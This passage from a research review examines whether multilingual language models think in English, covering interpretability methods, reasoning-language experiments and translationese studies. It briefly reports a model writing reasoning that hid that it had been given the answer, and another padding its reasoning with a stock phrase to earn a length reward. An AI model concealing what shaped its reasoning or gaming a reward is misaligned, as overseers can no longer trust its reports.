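The model can do all this without using *big* as a step toward *grand*. In the example, cutting the connection from largeness to *big* would not change the score of *grand*. A model that used English as a pivot could not produce the French word if it could no longer form the English one. Cutting these connections in a real model would therefore be a better test for a pivot than measuring their strength.

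*The Semantic Hub Hypothesis* (2024) finds a similar combination without splitting vectors into features. Its name comes from a neuroscience theory that a central hub in the brain combines information from regions that each handle one kind of input. In the language models, inputs with the same meaning had similar vectors in the intermediate layers, even across languages. The logit lens could decode these vectors into words from the language that dominated the training text. Interventions with English text also changed the output predictably when the input wasn't English.

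The study found similar behaviour for arithmetic expressions, and for images and audio in models that accept them. A picture has no language, so an English word decoded from a model's vectors for a picture isn't a translation. It could be an early sign of an English answer, or the closest English word to a concept, as *big* is in the example above.

### The missing parts of the graphs

The graphs for Claude 3.5 Haiku show that features for opposites matter, but not how the model gets from smallness to largeness. The features appear to work by changing where the model's attention goes, and the method copies the attention patterns from the original run without explaining them. A model with an English pivot would get from smallness to largeness by looking up the opposite of the English word *small*. The graphs therefore don't show whether Claude 3.5 Haiku finds the opposite of a word or of a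 concept.

Error nodes are another gap, because they represent whatever the transcoder failed to reproduce and researchers can't interpret them. If the model's vectors contained English words that the transcoder missed, the effects of those words would be in these nodes.

A translation step could also disappear from a graph even if the transcoder reproduced the model's output perfectly. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* demonstrates the problem in a small artificial model whose workings are known. A cross-layer transcoder can replace a chain of steps with a sum of single steps that gives the same output, and the penalty for using many features can favour this. The paper also offers preliminary evidence from real language models, where transcoders that work on one layer at a time sometimes give a very different circuit from the one a cross-layer transcoder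 gives for the same behaviour.

A model that pivots through English would get from *petit* to *grand* by way of *small* and then *big*. If a transcoder connected the features for largeness directly to *grand*, the graph would look like evidence for a shared concept even though the model had used an English word in between.

The swaps are less vulnerable to these problems because they change the original model and measure its answers, but they cover only a few simple prompts. Lindsey and colleagues say that their method gives satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they try, and that the published cases come from these successes.

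### Training with and without English

In the comparisons of Llama-2 with its Japanese and Chinese relatives, the models' vocabularies differed, and none had been trained from scratch on mostly non-English text. *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* avoids both problems by training 12-layer models on web text in English, German, French, Arabic and Chinese. English made up 20%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the text, and the other languages shared the rest equally. Another model was trained on equal amounts of the other four languages and no English.

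All the models used the same kind of tokenizer, trained on equal amounts of text from the five languages. The transcoders were also trained equally on all five languages, so the choice of features did not favor English. When the training data was 90% English, each of the other four languages made up 2.5% of the 3.55 billion tokens, or about 89 million.

The researchers scored how multilingual each feature was. They counted the text sequences in each language that activated it, converted the counts into shares $p_\ell$, and calculated their entropy, which they scaled to lie between 0 and 1:

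$$H = -\frac{1}{\log 5}\sum_{\ell} p_\ell \log p_\ell$$

A feature that responds only to German scores 0, one that responds equally to German and English scores 0.43, and one that responds equally to all five languages scores 1.

In every mix, the average score was fairly low in the early layers, rose in the middle and fell again toward the end. The model without English, which had four languages, showed the same curve, peaking at layers 5 and 6. Languages can therefore share middle layers without English or any dominant language, so finding this sharing in an English-heavy model isn't evidence that the model uses English as a pivot.

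But neither the score nor the overlap can rule out a strong English bias in the models that did learn from English. The models are also small, with about 178 million parameters. Llama-3.2-1B, a larger model included for comparison, showed the same general pattern, but 4-layer models trained on simple stories did not.

The late layers contained a few features that were active on at least half of the tokens in one language. When the researchers switched off these features for the original language and added those of another, words in the new language moved up sharply in the model's ranking. Getting the exact word right usually took further adjustments. English had fewer of these features than other languages. Like Lindsey and colleagues, the researchers interpret this as a sign that English is the default output.

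Circuits for articles and prepositions remained largely specific to each language. This agrees with Schut and colleagues, who rarely found English equivalents for such words in Llama and Aya. It is also compatible with the shared grammatical features that Brinkmann and colleagues found, because a model can represent "plural" in the same way across languages and still need separate circuits to choose the French word *des*.

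The share of English in the training data affected how well the circuits worked in other languages. In one test, the models had to give the opposite of *men*. The model trained on 90% English gave the wrong answer in Arabic, where it lacked a group of features for men and women that was present in most of the other languages. Adding the group corrected the answer. In models trained on 50% English or less, the group was present in Arabic too. The researchers believe that the group competes with a simpler circuit that just repeats the word *men*, and that the simpler circuit determines the answer when the group is weak.

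Even with equal training data, the models did better in English. Part of the reason may be how the tokenizer splits words. Arabic words averaged 1.97 tokens and English words 1.53, and the Arabic pieces matched meaningful parts of words much less often. For example, the tokenizer split the Arabic word for *radar* into *al-r*, *ad* and *ar*, and the first few layers had to reassemble the word before the shared features could activate. A model can therefore do better in English even if it doesn't use English internally to process other languages.

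The researchers also report that training on more English increased the overlap between the other languages' specific features and those of English from about 77% to 84%. These figures are hard to interpret because the paper counts a feature as specific to a language if at least half of the sequences that activate it are in that language. A feature could then be specific to two languages only if those sequences were split evenly between them, so the overlap should be close to zero. The figures must measure something else, and they can't establish that training on more English makes the other languages' features more like those of English.

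## When the reasoning is written out in English

The experiments so far looked for English in a model's vectors, but many recent models also write their reasoning in English before giving a German answer. Researchers often connect the two. *Choosing the Right Language Mode at Inference Time for Multilingual Reliability* (2026), for example, links models' better results in English both to English-centred internal states and to written reasoning that drifts into English. But in a Japanese case study, training completely changed the language of a model's written reasoning, while the logit lens showed little change in its middle layers.

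### Controlling the language of the reasoning

Asking a model to reason in a particular language often doesn't work. Qi, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Models Reason in Your Language*, gave six open models maths and science questions in 11 languages and told them which language to reason in. On problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, a 32-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 complied only 46% of the time. Its compliance depended heavily on the language, even when the question was in the requested language too:

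| Language of question and request | Reasoning in that language | Main alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Russian | 99.8% | none above 1% |
| German | 96.4% | English, 1.7% |
| Japanese | 8.8% | Chinese, 80.2% |
| French | 3.3% | English, 96.7% |

If written reasoning followed a hidden working language, German and French should differ less than this. The German result also depended on the language of the question. When the question was in English, 70% of the reasoning that should have been in German was in English.

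A prefix at the start of the reasoning works much better. When the reasoning began with a sentence in the target language saying that the model would think in that language, compliance rose to 98%, but accuracy on the AIME problems fell from 26% to 17%. On easier school problems, the same model's accuracy rose from 70.2% to 71.7%. Further training on as few as 100 examples per language also made a smaller model more likely to reason in Japanese, Thai or Telugu, though its accuracy again fell somewhat.

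English and Chinese dominate these models' training data, so the models have had much less training in writing long derivations in other languages. This could explain the drop on hard problems, so the drop doesn't show that the hidden computation is in English.

### A model trained to reason in Japanese

*Cost of Reasoning in non-English Languages* (Jinnai, 2026) describes CAT-Thinking, a model that always reasons in Japanese. It is based on a version of Qwen-3-8B that other developers had trained further on Japanese. That version shares the name Swallow with the Llama-2-based model that Zhong and colleagues studied, but they are different models.

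CAT-Thinking first learned to imitate reasoning that another model had translated into Japanese. It then went through reinforcement learning, in which it answered each question several times and training favoured the answers with the highest reward. At first the model received partial rewards for the right format, for reasoning in Japanese and for a correct answer. Later it received a reward only if both the format and the answer were right.

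The earlier training on Japanese text was essential. When Jinnai applied the imitation stage and the first reward stage directly to Qwen-3-8B, only six of 192 pieces of reasoning contained any Japanese after 15,000 steps, and only where the task had asked for it. The Swallow-based model switched completely within a few hundred steps. The table shows how often the reasoning contained Japanese:

| Test | CAT-Thinking | Swallow | Qwen-3-8B |
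|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2026, in English | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| GPQA (science), in English | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| GPQA, in Japanese | 100% | 73% | 34% |
| PolyMath (mathematics), in Japanese | 100% | 53% | 33% |

Reasoning counted as Japanese if it contained even one Japanese hiragana character, so English reasoning that quoted a Japanese question would have counted too. The figures for Swallow and Qwen-3 are therefore upper limits.

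CAT-Thinking was about as accurate as the two comparison models on most of the English tests. It did worse on GPQA and PolyMath in Japanese, where one might expect Japanese reasoning to help. Jinnai suspects this is because most of the training questions were in English. Japanese reasoning didn't help with cultural judgement either. On a test of everyday moral judgements in Japan, CAT-Thinking scored 86.7% and Swallow 88.3%.

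There is little evidence on how the language of reasoning affects the number of tokens used. For one biology question that both models answered correctly, CAT-Thinking wrote 1,646 characters of reasoning and Qwen-3 wrote 11,963. But CAT-Thinking was trained with a penalty on outputs of more than 4,096 tokens, and a Japanese character usually carries more information than a Latin letter, so this example can't show that reasoning in Japanese takes fewer tokens.

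Jinnai also applied the logit lens at the start of the reasoning and measured the preference for non-English over English tokens at each layer. Non-English tokens were grouped together because Japanese and Chinese share too many characters to separate reliably. Qwen-3 shifted to English at an earlier layer than the other two models. Swallow and CAT-Thinking had similar curves until the last few layers, where Swallow turned to English and CAT-Thinking to Japanese. On the four tests, CAT-Thinking's preference for non-English tokens in the last six layers was higher than Swallow's by 0.34 to 0.57, on a scale from 0 to 1. In the middle layers the difference was at most 0.1, and Swallow, which reasoned in English, had the higher value on the English science questions.

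Jinnai notes that CAT-Thinking's tokens looked mostly Japanese from the early layers and concludes that the change isn't just on the surface, but calls the logit lens "suggestive rather than causal evidence". The measurement also covers only the first token of the reasoning, and 85% of the time CAT-Thinking began its reasoning with some version of the same sentence, asking whether it was permitted to solve the problem. Jinnai thinks the model learned this as an easy way to reach the minimum length that earned a reward. The readout may therefore show the model preparing a stock phrase rather than solving the problem. The comparison with Swallow fits the simple explanation that training on Japanese text changed the middle layers and the later training mostly changed the output language.

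### Reasoning language and the variety of answers

The language of the reasoning can affect an answer even when the answer itself is in another language. *Language of Thought Shapes Output Diversity in Large Language Models* tested this with English questions that have no single right answer. The model reasoned in one of 15 languages, and a second prefix, placed after the reasoning, made it answer in English. For each question and language, the experimenters collected 15 answers, and a classifier grouped those that were effectively the same. The score is the number of groups divided by 15:

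| Model | English reasoning | German reasoning | Hebrew reasoning | Average of 14 non-English languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 28.6% | 35.7% | 41.3% | 36.0% |
| Qwen3-14B | 26.2% | 28.9% | 36.9% | 31.5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 35.0% | 39.7% | 43.4% | 40.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 38.3% | 41.1% | 49.6% | 46.0% |

For the smallest model, switching from English to German reasoning raised the number of different answers from about 4.3 to 5.4 out of 15. Using a different language for each of the 15 answers raised it to 6.6. The gains were smaller on a second set of questions, where the 32-billion-parameter model's answers varied slightly less with German reasoning than with English.

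The results suggest that the language of the reasoning affects the content of the answers and not only the wording, since otherwise the English answers should have been equally varied. But the effect might simply be added noise. A model with less practice in a language may be less certain of each next word, which would make its reasoning more random. The quality scores fell by only one or two points out of 100, but they measured relevance and fluency, so a random but well-written idea would have scored well.

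The gains were largest for languages whose vectors were furthest from those of English reasoning, with correlations between 0.72 and 0.88. The vectors were averaged over the whole reasoning text and over all layers, including the first and last, which handle the words of the particular language. The distances therefore don't show that the model uses different concepts in each language.

### Does it help to translate first?

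*Do Multilingual Language Models Think Better in English?* (Etxaniz, Azkune and colleagues, 2023) found that models scored higher when they first translated test questions into English and then answered their own translations. Across five tasks, this raised the average score of the largest LLaMA model from 43.1% to 46.6%, and that of the largest XGLM, a more multilingual model, from 43.4% to 45.7%. In four of the tasks the models wrote no reasoning, so a direct answer depended entirely on hidden computation. If that computation had already translated every question into English without losing anything, writing out a translation first should have brought little gain. Gains tended to be larger for bigger models and, among those, for languages with more training text.

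At most, this rules out a perfect hidden translation. Suppose that a model solves 80% of a set of problems in English, 72% in German, and 76% if it translates the German into English first. It would score 72% in German if it translated internally and garbled one question in ten, but it could also score 72% without translating, if it were worse at German.

The gain may also have other causes. Writing a translation gives the model many more passes through its layers before it has to answer. Having it paraphrase the question in German first would control for this. The tests also favoured English, since human translators had produced all the datasets. Translating a question into English may remove some of the awkwardness they introduced. Some of the instructions in other languages were machine translations from English.

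More recent results are mixed. Elhady, Agirre and Artetxe (2026), in *Cross-lingual Self-Consistency for Multilingual Reasoning with Language Models*, repeated the comparison with three Qwen2.5 models on school maths problems. Translating first brought almost no average gain for the smallest model and a little over two points for the others. They then trained the models to give the same answer to a problem in every language, using 1,000 English questions that the models translated themselves, without correct answers. The results for German were:

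| Model | German reasoning | Translating into English first | German reasoning after training | English questions before training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 41.2% | 44.2% | 53.6% | 52.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 60.4% | 67.6% | 75.2% | 78.6% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 61.6% | 66.0% | 89.2% | 84.2% |

After training, the largest model did better when reasoning in German than it had in English before training. Another training method, which led the same model to reason in English and answer in German, reached 86.4% and used about three times as many tokens across languages. The model evidently didn't need to write in English to solve German problems. Some of the improvement may be unrelated to reasoning, though. Before training, the 7-billion-parameter model scored lower in Spanish and Russian than the smallest model, which suggests that something like answer format was lowering its scores.

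*When Language Shapes Thought* (2025) reports the opposite of the 2023 result for factual questions. GPT and Gemini models answered them better in the original language than in English translation for every language tested, and Llama and Mistral did so for most.

In *Why Do Multilingual Reasoning Gaps Emerge in Reasoning Language Models?*, Kang, Hwang and colleagues (2025) measured how much models that already reason in English lose by translating the question themselves. Inserting a correct English translation at the start of the reasoning raised Qwen3-4B's accuracy on easy maths problems from 29.3% to 88.0% in Swahili, but only from 88.0% to 89.6% in German. Understanding the question was the main obstacle in Swahili, while German accuracy had little room to improve. In *Learning When to Translate for Multilingual Reasoning*, Kang and Kim (2026) trained models to call an external translator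 only when they needed one. The models rarely called it for languages with plenty of training text.

A small gain in German still can't confirm hidden translation, because we would expect one whether a model translated German perfectly or understood it without translating.

### What written English says about hidden computation

When a model writes out its reasoning in English, it really is using English as an intermediate language, and information can be lost as in any translation. *The Reasoning Lingua Franca* (2025) describes a question in which someone sent two letters to each of several people. When the model reasoned in English, it treated this as two letters in total and reached the wrong answer. It reasoned correctly in the language of the question.

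A model trained on English reasoning will tend to write its reasoning in English whatever its middle layers do, so the written English is weak evidence that the model also works through English internally. The text is also not a reliable record of the computation. To create training examples for a related model, Jinnai put the correct answer in its instructions. The model then wrote reasoning that seemed to reach the answer independently, without mentioning that it had been given the answer.

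Written English also makes English in the model's internal states harder to study. The *flower* that Wendler and colleagues decoded had to come from the model, because the prompt contained no English. But a model that has just written a page of English can draw on that text while producing the German answer. An English word decoded from its middle layers may then come from the text, rather than reflect how the model normally handles German.

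The same problem affects poems. Suppose a model plans a German poem by drafting an English couplet that rhymes *light* with *night*, then translates it closely. The German lines will end in *Licht* and *Nacht*, which don't rhyme. The written English draft is enough to explain this translation error, so the poem would not be evidence of hidden English.

But English reasoning doesn't always contain an English draft. A model might write in English that *Licht* rhymes with *Gesicht* (face) and build its German lines around those words. There would then be no English rhyme to carry over, even though most of the planning was in English. A reader can't tell from the finished poem whether there was an English draft, and chat services often hide or summarise the reasoning. Switching the reasoning off removes any such draft, but it also prevents the model from revising bad rhymes before it answers,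 so more rhymes might fail for reasons unrelated to English.

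## English traces in the style of other languages

If a model composed its sentences in English and translated them, its German should read like a translation. Several studies have found English influence in what models write or prefer in other languages. But models also learn from a lot of text translated from English, which could give them the same style even if they never used English internally.

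### What English influence looks like

*Translationese* is wording or grammar that shows the influence of another language from which a text was, or seems to have been, translated. Some typical examples are:

| Type | Influenced by English | Usual wording | English model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idiom | *am Ende des Tages* | *letztlich* | at the end of the day |
| Verb pattern | *Das Wasser fühlt kalt* | *Das Wasser fühlt sich kalt an* | the water feels cold |
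| Body part | *Ich habe meinen Arm gebrochen* | *Ich habe mir den Arm gebrochen* | I broke my arm |
| Word order | *weil sie hat keine Zeit* | *weil sie keine Zeit hat* | because she has no time |
| Punctuation | *Am Morgen, ging sie heim* | *Am Morgen ging sie heim* | in the morning, she went home |
| Preposition (French) | *Je joue le violoncelle* | *Je joue du violoncelle* | I play the cello |

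The sentences about the water, the arm and the cello come from *I play of the cello* (Nakai, Hsu and colleagues, 2026). *Toward Human-Centered AI-Assisted Terminology Work* (2025) warns that models may also invent technical terms by translating English ones literally, even where the other language has an established term. A blog note, *Incorrect Translations of ChatGPT*, reports that many users find ChatGPT's German unidiomatic and suggests that English patterns may be the cause, but gives no data.

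The influence of English often shows only in how frequently a writer uses a word or structure, while each sentence is correct on its own. Measuring it therefore takes either many texts or pairs of sentences that differ in one respect.

### Which sentences models prefer

*Multilingual BERT has an accent* (Papadimitriou, Lopez and Jurafsky, 2022) is an early study of this kind. Multilingual BERT is an older type of model that fills in missing words instead of writing continuous text. The researchers chose structures where Spanish and Greek allow a choice and English doesn't. Spanish speakers often leave out a subject pronoun, and Greek speakers can put the subject before or after the verb.

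For Spanish, they collected 283 natural sentences with a subject pronoun and 2,656 without one. They took the model's score for the main verb as a stand-in for the probability of the sentence, and calculated

$$r = \frac{\text{average score of sentences with the English-like structure}}{\text{average score of sentences with the other structure}}$$

The ratio was significantly higher for multilingual BERT than for a model trained only on Spanish. The Greek test, which compared 1,446 sentences with the subject first and 425 with the verb first, gave the same result. Papadimitriou and her co-authors offered two explanations, which are still the main ones. The model's internal space might be biased toward English, or its Spanish and Greek training text might include many translations from English. The comparison with single-language models can't show which is right, because those models may have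 learned from text with fewer translations.

Nakai and colleagues tested 39 more recent models on 5,583 sentence pairs in English and six other languages. One sentence in each pair used the natural construction, and the other copied a construction from another language. Native speakers wrote the pairs and judged how much better the natural version was. The pairs covered body parts, everyday activities and sensory experiences.

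A model usually gives a shorter sentence a higher probability, and the same is true of a sentence made of common words. The researchers corrected for both with a score called SLOR:

$$\mathrm{SLOR}(S) = \frac{\log p(S) - \log p_{\mathrm{uni}}(S)}{|S|}$$

Here $p(S)$ is the probability the model assigns to the sentence, $p_{\mathrm{uni}}(S)$ is its probability based on word frequencies alone, and $|S|$ is its length in tokens. Suppose *Das Wasser fühlt sich kalt an* has six tokens, with $\log p(S) = -27$ and $\log p_{\mathrm{uni}}(S) = -51$, so it scores 4. The incorrect *Das Wasser fühlt kalt* has four tokens, with values of −22 and −36, so it scores 3.5. The model passes because the correct sentence scores higher, even though the incorrect one is more probable.

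The 28 models trained mainly on English usually preferred the natural construction in English. They were less consistent in German, Swedish, Portuguese, Japanese and Chinese, where they often preferred a construction copied from English. The 11 models with a stronger focus on other languages did better in their own focus languages than in other non-English ones. Model size made little difference.

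A model with weak Japanese might accept any foreign construction, so these results alone don't show that English is special. The researchers therefore also wrote Japanese sentences that copied constructions from German, Swedish, French, Portuguese and Chinese. Models were often worse at rejecting the English-derived sentences than those derived from the other languages. This is good evidence for an influence from English in particular. That influence could arise inside the model, or it could come from the training text, where translations into Japanese may be mostly from English. Nakai and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't separate these two explanations.

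### What models write

A model that prefers one of two prepared sentences may not show that preference in its own writing. Guo, Conia and colleagues (2024) asked six models to write descriptions for 3,722 Wikipedia entries in English, Chinese and French in *Do Large Language Models Have an English "Accent"?* They then compared the descriptions as a group with the human-written entries.

For vocabulary, they used the Jensen–Shannon divergence. If $P$ and $Q$ are the word frequencies in the human and model texts and $M$ is their average, it is

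$$\mathrm{JSD}(P\,\|\,Q) = \tfrac12 D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,M) + \tfrac12 D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q\,\|\,M)$$

where $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far one distribution is from another. The result is zero if the frequencies are identical. Different samples of human text also differ from each other, so the first row of the table gives a baseline:

| Texts compared with human writing | English | Chinese | French |
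|---|---|---|---|
| Other human texts | 23.1% | 25.9% | 24.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 26.8% | 33.3% | 31.5% |
| Qwen2-7B | 25.3% | 37.1% | 31.2% |
| Mistral-v0.3-7B | 23.3% | 39.0% | 28.7% |

All three models were further from the human baseline in Chinese and French than in English. For grammar, the researchers turned each sentence into a tree of parts of speech and the relations between them, and counted the small patterns that pairs of trees had in common. They then compared the similarity within each group of texts with the similarity between the groups:

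$$\text{divergence} = \bar K_{\text{human, human}} + \bar K_{\text{model, model}} - 2\,\bar K_{\text{human, model}}$$

Each $\bar K$ is an average similarity. All the models differed clearly from human writers in all three languages, including English. Part of the divergence is therefore a style that models have in any language, and a large divergence isn't necessarily a sign of an English accent.

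The clearest sign of English was in particular patterns in the Chinese that Llama-3.1 wrote. The counts are per 40,000 sequences of the same length:

| Pattern | Human English | Human Chinese | Llama-3.1's Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two adjectives joined by a word for "and" | 37 | 4 | 22 |
| Pronoun, auxiliary, verb (as in "he was named") | 175 | 10 | 56 |
| Preposition, determiner, noun, preposition (as in "at the end of") | 300 | 3 | 22 |

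Chinese often omits the conjunction and uses fewer passives than English. But the researchers picked these patterns because they were frequent in English and in the model's Chinese, so the table can't show how common such patterns are overall.

The models wrote less natural Chinese when the instructions were in English than when they were in Chinese. For French, the effect varied between models. Some of the English influence in Chinese may therefore come from English in the prompt.

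Valentini, Wright and colleagues (2026), in *An Investigation of Translationese in the Generations of Multilingual Large Language Models*, tested more directly whether a model's German looks translated. They trained a classifier to distinguish speeches originally given in German in the European Parliament from English speeches that people had translated into German. The classifier used function words, parts of speech, punctuation and sentence length, and was right 99.8% of the time. They then gave it German passages that models had written in the style of the parliament, without translating anything.

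The classifier labelled 60.2% of the passages by Gemini-2.0-Flash and 37.6% of those by Llama-3.3-70B as translated. For Spanish, the figures were 56.6% and 34.7%. It also labelled some of the models' English as translated. This nearly disappeared in a second test with more carefully selected speeches, but the German still looked more translated than the English.

Frequent use of *auch* ("also") was the strongest sign of original German, and *äußerst* ("extremely") was a sign of translation. The models mostly avoided overusing *äußerst*, but they used *auch* more like translators. A reader would hardly notice this difference. A native speaker who judged single sentences marked 37.5% of Llama's as translated and none of Gemini's. These percentages probably rest on about eight sentences per model, since the 60 German sentences came from several kinds of text.

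The prompts may have raised the classifier's figures. Each prompt included the first sentence of a speech and asked the model to continue in the same style. Native speakers rewrote the German instructions to avoid translationese, but the opening sentences came from English speeches, so the German versions were apparently translations. If so, a model that followed the instruction would have imitated translated German.

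### Puns, bats and cover letters

In *Don't Trust ChatGPT when your Question is not in English*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) looked for signs of translation in a model's answers instead of its style. They tested the GPT-3.5 version of ChatGPT, which is now several generations old.

They began with three types of bilingual speaker from linguistics. A *compound* bilingual has one set of concepts shared by both languages. A *coordinate* bilingual has a separate set for each. A *subordinate* bilingual has one set, tied to the dominant language, and translates between that language and the other. In a model, these roughly correspond to a language-neutral concept space, largely separate processing and an English pivot. An English-biased concept space has no counterpart among them.

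To tell the types apart, the researchers divided tasks by whether they survive translation. Let $f$ solve a task and $g$ translate a text. The task survives translation if

$$g(f(x)) = f(g(x))$$

In that case, solving the problem and translating the answer gives the same result as translating the problem and solving it in the other language. This is true of arithmetic, but usually not of puns, whose double meaning may exist only in the original language, or of formal letters, because each language has its own conventions.

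A compound model should do equally well in every language on tasks that translation doesn't change. If a model doesn't, its results on tasks that translation does change, such as those involving puns, should show whether it is coordinate or subordinate. A coordinate model should handle these tasks differently in each language, while a subordinate model should give similar results in every language, even where translation has removed the pun.

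The researchers also wanted to compare how ChatGPT reached its answers across languages, using a method they call *response back-translation*. They had it answer a translated question, explain its answer in that language, and translate the explanation back. They then measured how similar this was to its explanation for the original question, and took similarity as a sign of the same internal reasoning.

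On 50 questions of each kind, ChatGPT's accuracy was:

| Task | English | French | German | Spanish | Japanese | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common sense | 68% | 58% | 52% | 54% | 48% | 52% |
| Facts | 96% | 96% | 94% | 94% | 80% | 68% |

In mathematics, the model scored 90% in English and averaged over ten points lower in the other languages. Zhang and colleagues take these gaps as evidence against a compound model, one in which languages fully share concepts. But such a model could also do worse in Chinese if it had less training in reading and writing the language.

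The explanations are even weaker evidence. For common-sense questions, explanations in German, Spanish, Japanese and Chinese were more similar to the English ones (0.868 on average) than to the French ones (0.849), which the researchers interpret as dependence on English. But the same calculation with their mathematics figures gives 0.924 for both English and French, and for factual questions the similarity to French is slightly higher. Like written reasoning, such explanations also don't reliably show how the model reached its answer.

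The pun test was hard to interpret because ChatGPT said yes to almost every sentence. Its accuracy at deciding whether a sentence contained a pun was about 50%, the same as guessing. Zhang and colleagues therefore measured how often it correctly located the pun:

| Original language | In the original | After translation |
|---|---|---|
| English | 96.5% | 64.6% in French, 60.7% in Spanish, 51.1% in Chinese |
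| French | 88.6% | 81.3% in English |
| Spanish | 69.7% | 71.4% in English |

A drop is expected if translation destroys many puns. ChatGPT may have succeeded on the rest without going back to the English, because some puns survive translation. The pun in *Astronauts work in a nice atmosphere*, one of the test sentences, also works in French and German, where the word for *atmosphere* has the same two meanings.

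In a more revealing answer, ChatGPT found an English pun in a Chinese sentence that had none. The English version says that a bicycle can't stand on its own because it is *two-tired*, which sounds like *too tired*. The Chinese version says only that it has two tyres, but ChatGPT, answering in Chinese, explained the pun by the sound of the English words, as one would expect from an English pivot. But the joke is well known, and ChatGPT may have recognised it. It could also have made the English connection only while writing the explanation, since the question suggested that there might be a pun. In French and Spanish, where the translations kept a word for *tired*, it explained the supposed pun without mentioning English.

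Zhang and colleagues also asked ChatGPT in Chinese for a famous brand of baseball bat. Chinese has different words for the animal and the equipment, but ChatGPT gave the same answer whichever word they used. When they replaced the animal with a tiger, it correctly replied that the question made no sense. The researchers call this strong evidence of subordinate bilingualism, because only the English word connects the two meanings. Their test resembles the one with *Fledermaus*, which would help to separate an English word from a concept in patching experiments.

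However, a person who knows both languages would also guess that someone asking about a baseball *Fledermaus* had mistranslated *bat*. ChatGPT may have corrected the mistake the same way, which requires knowing the English word but not translating every Chinese question into English.

ChatGPT's Chinese cover letters showed English influence in ordinary prose. It ended 54% of 250 letters with a word for "sincerely" and 38.4% with one for "regards". Only two letters (0.8%) had the proper Chinese closing. Phrases such as the Chinese for "avid outdoor enthusiast" also read like literal translations.

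Zhang and colleagues conclude that ChatGPT was a mixture of the coordinate and subordinate types, with a large subordinate part. Their results show that it sometimes drew on English words and conventions when answering in Chinese, but they can't show that it did so by translating internally. It could have learned the letter closings from Chinese letters translated from English.

### Translated text in the training data

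If part of a model's German training text is translated from English, the model learns the style of those translations. It can then write *am Ende des Tages* because the phrase appeared often in its German training text, without using the English idiom "at the end of the day".

Language models have a lot of translated text to learn from. *Diversity and Homogenisation in Generative AI Translation* (Shterionov, van Helleman and Vanmassenhove, 2026) cites a 2024 study by Thompson and colleagues, which found that machines had translated a substantial amount of the web's multilingual content. In languages with little text online, machine translations may be a large fraction of the text available.

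Instruction-tuning data may contain even more translated text than pretraining data. Guo and colleagues looked for openly available instruction data originally written in the target language, and found none for French and only a few sets for Chinese. A model can therefore be trained on millions of pages originally written in French and still learn how to answer questions mostly from translations.

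*Lost in Literalism* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence that such data affect style, although that evidence comes from translation tasks. Three professional translators marked unnatural passages in translations by several models. They marked more than a fifth of the text as translationese in 45% of the translations from English into Chinese and 51% of those from German into English.

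Some of the German-to-English errors were overly literal translations. The German verb *aufwarten mit* means "to offer", but its parts suggest "to wait with". One model wrote that some amplifiers "wait with an authenticity that is absolutely staggering". Models can translate too literally in either direction, and an English pivot can't explain this error because German influenced the English.

The same models could write more naturally. When GPT-4 revised its own translations, the share with significant translationese fell from 43% to 25%. Asking for a natural style in the original request didn't help consistently. Li and colleagues suspected that models pick up literal translation from their fine-tuning examples, so the translators checked 500 examples from a widely used collection. In 34% of the German–English examples and 40% of the English–Chinese ones, more than a fifth of the text was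 translationese.

To test this explanation, the researchers trained models on the original examples and on versions that GPT-4 had polished. Translators ranked the results of three training methods from 1 (most natural) to 3:

| Training examples | English to Chinese | German to English |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| Translated afresh by GPT-4 | 2.2 | 2.0 |
| Polished by GPT-4 | 1.4 | 1.7 |

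Removing the least natural fifth of the training examples also made translations more natural and slightly better (second row), so the improvement probably did not come only from imitating a stronger model. Changing the training data therefore changes how literal a model's translations are, and the same could be true when it writes German without translating.

Guo and colleagues found something similar for free writing in Chinese. They had a model translate human-written Chinese answers into English and back, then trained Llama-3.1 to prefer the originals. On question answering, the trained model's grammatical divergence from human writing fell from 12.2% to 9.4%, but its vocabulary barely changed.

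Neither experiment rules out that models translate internally from English. If they do, training on more natural text could teach them to translate less literally, and their style would improve in the same way.

### How to separate the two explanations

The simplest test would vary the amount of English and the amount of translated German in the training text separately. Researchers could train four otherwise similar models and look for English traces in their German:

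| Training text | If translated data cause the traces | If English inside the model causes them |
|---|---|---|
| Original German only | none | none |
| Original German and English | none | traces |
| Original and translated German, no English | traces | none |
| Original and translated German, and English | traces | traces |

The second and third rows distinguish between the explanations. None of the studies discussed here trained such models, and finding enough German text that is certainly original would be difficult. Valentini and colleagues propose a more practical approach of comparing existing models whose developers have documented their training data.

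Even traces in the second row wouldn't prove that the model uses English as a pivot and translates from it. The model might instead have an English bias in a shared space, meaning that it learned a grammatical pattern mainly from English and applies it to German because the two languages share part of the model's grammar.

Valentini and colleagues found that models' German looks more translated than their Greek and Pashto. This is the opposite of what we would expect if models relied more on English in languages where they have less training text. The researchers suggest the reason is that the training data contain fewer translations into Greek and Pashto, but this is hard to reconcile with the finding that machine translation makes up a larger share of the web in smaller languages. The comparison is uncertain because each language had its own classifier. The one for Pashto was right only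 87.5% of the time, and some of the Wikipedia articles used to train it as examples of original Pashto may have been translations.

A better test would use a model trained mostly on Japanese, with German training text that was mostly either written in German or translated from English. If the model internally translates from Japanese, its German should show traces of Japanese, whereas the translated training text should leave traces of English. Nakai and colleagues don't test this with their Japanese sentences, because they look for the influence of other languages on Japanese, not the influence of Japanese on other languages.

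Researchers could also teach an existing model an invented English idiom, such as *to salt the ladder* for delaying a project. No German text would contain a literal version, so if the model learned the idiom only from English examples and then wrote *die Leiter salzen* in a German story about a delay, it could not have picked the phrase up from translated German. If only the meaning carried over, the model should write that someone delayed the project.

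## How a model arrives at a rhyme word

An English-only rhyme pair in a German poem would require the model to use the sound of English words when it chooses a line ending. To look for this in the right place, researchers need to know when a model chooses a rhyme and what it represents at that point. Claude 3.5 Haiku sometimes represents specific rhyme words before it starts the line. Most of the open models researchers have tested seem to depend instead on the last word of the previous line.

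### Two ways to end a line

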